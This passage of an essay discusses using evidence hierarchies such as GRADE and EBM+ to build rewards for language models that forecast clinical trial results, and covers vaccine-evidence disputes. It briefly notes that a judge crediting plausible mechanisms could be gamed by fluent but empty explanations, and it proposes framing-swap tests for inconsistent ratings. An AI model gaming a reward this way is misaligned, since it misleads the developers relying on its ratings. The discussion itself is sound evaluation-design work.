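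On the contest's summer 2025 questions, GPT-5 was right 74% of the time about whether a treatment would beat its comparison, but only 58% about whether a trial would meet its stated goal (both figures adjusted for how common each answer was). A simple neural network scored about 68% on both. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so newer ones may do better. The contest scores only the chosen answer, so forecasts of 51% and 99% count the same. A developer would also have to collect probabilities. *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) uses the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probabilities, and reports that its model beat forecasts based on the average success rate in all three phases of drug testing.

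In preliminary experiments, *CT Open* found that giving language models animal and observational studies consistently made their forecasts worse, while results from similar completed trials sometimes helped. This seems to support the traditional hierarchy, but the models may have used the studies badly. One small model found a comparable trial, MARVEL, but didn't take into account that the new trial was enrolling the patients MARVEL had excluded, a mistake a GRADE rater would call a failure to consider indirectness.

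*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that models will overestimate success because journals publish too few failures, and proposes testing this on 200 to 500 finished trials. The prediction is plausible for drugs, although Igoe and colleagues found the opposite error in their biology questions.

Some researchers want to use a trained forecaster as a reward model instead of waiting for results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) suggests this for AI research, and *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar proposal. A forecaster could save a lot of time, since testing the 33 unpublished ideas in the 2025 paper took experts about 103 hours each. The paper's system correctly predicted whether an idea would beat a baseline method for 21 of the 33, but that could easily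 be luck. A frozen forecaster would also bring back method lock-in through its learned weights.

### When the answer key is a trial

If later randomised trials supply the correct answers for the reward, the hierarchy is still built into it, because an observational study that disagrees with a trial always counts as mistaken. The database analysis of three-drug inhalers would count as mistaken too, though its result differed from the IMPACT trial's perhaps because patients in the trial had to give up medicines that were working.

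Rewarding forecasts of trials can also reward bad advice. In the imaginary trial of folic acid started at the first antenatal visit, a model that forecasts "no effect" deserves full marks, but a doctor who uses that forecast to advise against folic acid before conception will do harm. The developer has to specify the timing in the question, which requires knowing when the neural tube closes.

Still, this use of trials is less restrictive than GRADE's. The developer assumes only that a good trial is the best available check on a treatment's effect, and a model can give laboratory findings whatever weight helps it predict the result. Supporters of EBM+ could welcome this but object that evidence of mechanisms has other uses, such as judging whether a result applies to older patients. The developer could also check forecasts against other kinds of evidence, such as a registered emulation of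 a trial in health records or a comparison with the usual course of a rare disease. But choosing which of these to trust reopens the argument that the forecasts were supposed to avoid.

The trials that take place are also a selected group. Suppose 1,000 drugs have a promising laboratory mechanism, and companies test the 200 that look best. Of those, 120 work. Of the other 800, 160 would have worked, but nobody finds out. A model trained on the tested drugs learns that drugs with a promising mechanism work 60% of the time, but for the untested drugs, where doctors need the most help, the figure is 20%.

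Funders could reduce this problem by testing some drugs chosen at random. A calibrated model might also help them choose informative experiments. Igoe and colleagues used their trained models to estimate which experiment would reduce uncertainty most. The first experiment chosen this way gave about 2.5 times as much information as the first one chosen by the best leading model. The advantage disappeared in one of their three fields, and they assumed every experiment cost the same, which is far from true of clinical trials.

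### Weight evidence by its track record

The outcomes of past forecasts could also set the weights directly. Suppose researchers look back at 100 heart drugs that later worked and 100 that failed, and find early laboratory support for 60 of the first group and 30 of the second. The likelihood ratio for laboratory support is then

0.60 / 0.30 = 2

Replacing the earlier guess of 4 with that ratio makes the odds that zelvarin works 1.5 × 3 × 2, or 9 to 1, a 90% probability. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.4 to 2.8. With only 10 drugs in each group and the same proportions, it would run from 0.7 to 5.8, and researchers couldn't tell whether laboratory support was evidence that a drug works.

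Each type of question needs its own weights. When Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two of their fields and tested it on the third, its probabilities remained about the right size, but its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not carry over. Narrower types give more relevant weights but contain fewer past cases. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) suggests forecasting many studies to learn where the forecasts do well.

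Swaen and van Amelsvoort made an earlier attempt to learn weights. Williamson describes how they took a list of signs of causation, such as a strong association or a plausible mechanism, and estimated the weight of each from IARC's past verdicts on carcinogens. He objects that judging how far each sign was present is rather arbitrary, and that the weights may not suit future chemicals, let alone treatments. Weights learned from a panel's verdicts also reproduce the panel's habits. Learning from later study results avoids that last problem but not the other two.

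Track records go out of date too. Laboratory methods improve, and once a company knows that a kind of study carries a high weight, it will produce more such studies, including poor ones.

### Date the rules

A developer who has to use a fixed rule can at least record when and why it was adopted. A line in the zelvarin rubric might read:

- **Rule:** laboratory findings alone do not raise the rating.
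- **Adopted:** October 2026.
- **Reason:** too few comparisons of early evidence about mechanisms with later trials.
- **Review:** when 100 such comparisons exist for heart drugs, when GRADE's guidance changes, or after two years.
- **Change:** if the 95% interval for the likelihood ratio lies wholly above 1.

The developer commits to the test before seeing the result, as MacIntyre's team did by including a group that wore respirators all shift. This makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away.

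Reviews cost money, since each revision means relabelling questions and retraining the model. They can also become a formality if the test for changing a rule is too hard to pass, but if it is too easy, the rule will change with every chance result. An official body's announcement should prompt a review but not decide its outcome. A rubric that automatically followed the CDC would have changed its hepatitis B advice for newborns in December 2025, whatever the agency's reasons.

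### Would EBM+ make a better reward?

EBM+ deals with cases that a simple GRADE checker misses, such as folic acid given too late, but it has a serious weakness as a reward. A language model can write a convincing five-link mechanism for almost any treatment in seconds, so a judge that gives marks for plausible mechanisms will end up rewarding fluent writing. This is especially likely if the judge accepts related ideas in place of the right one, as the judges that Mahmoud and colleagues studied sometimes did.

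The rule of taking the lower status gives some protection, since a good story can't make up for a missing correlation. Human panels also have safeguards against the malleability that worries EBM+'s critics. Williamson reports that IARC sometimes removes an assessor mid-meeting over a conflict of interest, and that it bars scientists from evaluating their own studies. A developer could copy the second rule by using a judge from a different model family than the model it evaluates, though the two might still share some mistakes.

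Turning EBM+ into a formula would still require judgement. Williamson discusses E-synthesis, a method that combines signs of causation in a network of probabilities supplied by experts. He expects experts to give very different numbers and thinks the method's complexity would make bias harder to spot.

Defenders of a single explicit standard also argue that, when there are several, someone selling a useless treatment can appeal to whichever one favours it. If the treatment has a 20% chance of passing each of three independent standards, it has a 49% chance of passing at least one, but only a 0.8% chance of passing all three. So the danger comes from letting any one standard suffice. But requiring all three would also exclude useful treatments, since one with an 80% chance of passing each would pass all three only 51% of the time. Real standards overlap, so the differences would be smaller.

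EBM+ therefore looks safer as a source of checks than of bonus points. A rubric could reward the model for asking whether a trial gave the treatment early enough, or whether the body might compensate for the drug, and for citing a study in its answer.

### What a looser standard can let in

Opponents of vaccination also criticise evidence hierarchies, often with the same arguments as philosophers. In *Seven philosophical criticisms of Evidence-Based Medicine and evidence hierarchies*, Toby Rogers, a political economist who opposes vaccines, cites Worrall on randomisation and the philosopher Adam La Caze on the neglect of basic science. He also quotes Michael Rawlins, who told the Royal College of Physicians in 2008 that hierarchies should be replaced by a diversity of approaches. Rogers ends by calling for medicine based on individual patients, life experience, intuition and "personal sovereignty".

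That conclusion doesn't follow from the criticisms. Rawlins wanted decisions to rest on all the available evidence, which for vaccines includes large observational studies that found no more autism among vaccinated children than among unvaccinated children. Someone who gave such studies more weight would have more reason to trust vaccines.

David Gorski, a cancer surgeon, replied on Science-Based Medicine, a blog that has criticised EBM since 2008 for ignoring scientific plausibility. He admits he could almost have written some of Rogers's passages himself. Much of his reply concerns Rogers's motives, which don't show whether an argument is wrong, but his check of Rogers's references is more useful. In a companion article, Rogers contrasts first reports of drug side effects, 75% of which later proved right, with cancer trials, 75% to 80% of which he says can't be replicated. The papers he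 cites for the second figure are about laboratory research, not randomised trials. If anything, they show why laboratory findings need checking in patients.

Gorski also says that he and his colleagues use basic science mainly to reject treatments that would have to break the laws of physics, such as homeopathy, or to demand much stronger trials of very unlikely ones. He suspects that Rogers wants to use it to accept treatments. A reward could likewise give basic science more weight against a treatment than for it, but this would miss treatments whose mechanism scientists don't yet understand unless good trials could still outweigh the doubt.

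People can misuse a strict standard as well. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, has called for placebo-controlled trials of every vaccine on the childhood schedule. Gorski answers that it would be unethical to give children a placebo when an effective vaccine exists. Science-Based Medicine's *HHS is weaponizing evidence based medicine to falsely portray vaccines as unsafe* calls the insistence on such trials "methodolatry" and points out that some of the vaccines, including the one against chickenpox, did have placebo trials. Meanwhile, Kennedy's advisers questioned the safety of hepatitis B vaccination for babies. In PBS's *RFK Jr. says the Trump administration is following gold standard science*, Flor Munoz, a specialist in children's infections, said that the safety discussion rested only on "case reports and anecdotes". If she is right, officials were demanding placebo-controlled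 trials to show that vaccines are safe while accepting the weakest kind of evidence that they cause harm.

A developer can test a model for this kind of switching by giving it the same studies twice, described once as evidence about a vaccine and once as evidence about a vitamin pill, or once as showing a benefit and once as showing a harm. The model earns the reward only if its ratings match or it names a relevant difference, such as a trial being too small to detect a rare side effect. Doctors may still want to act on weaker evidence when the possible harm is severe, but that is a reason to change the recommendation, not the rating.
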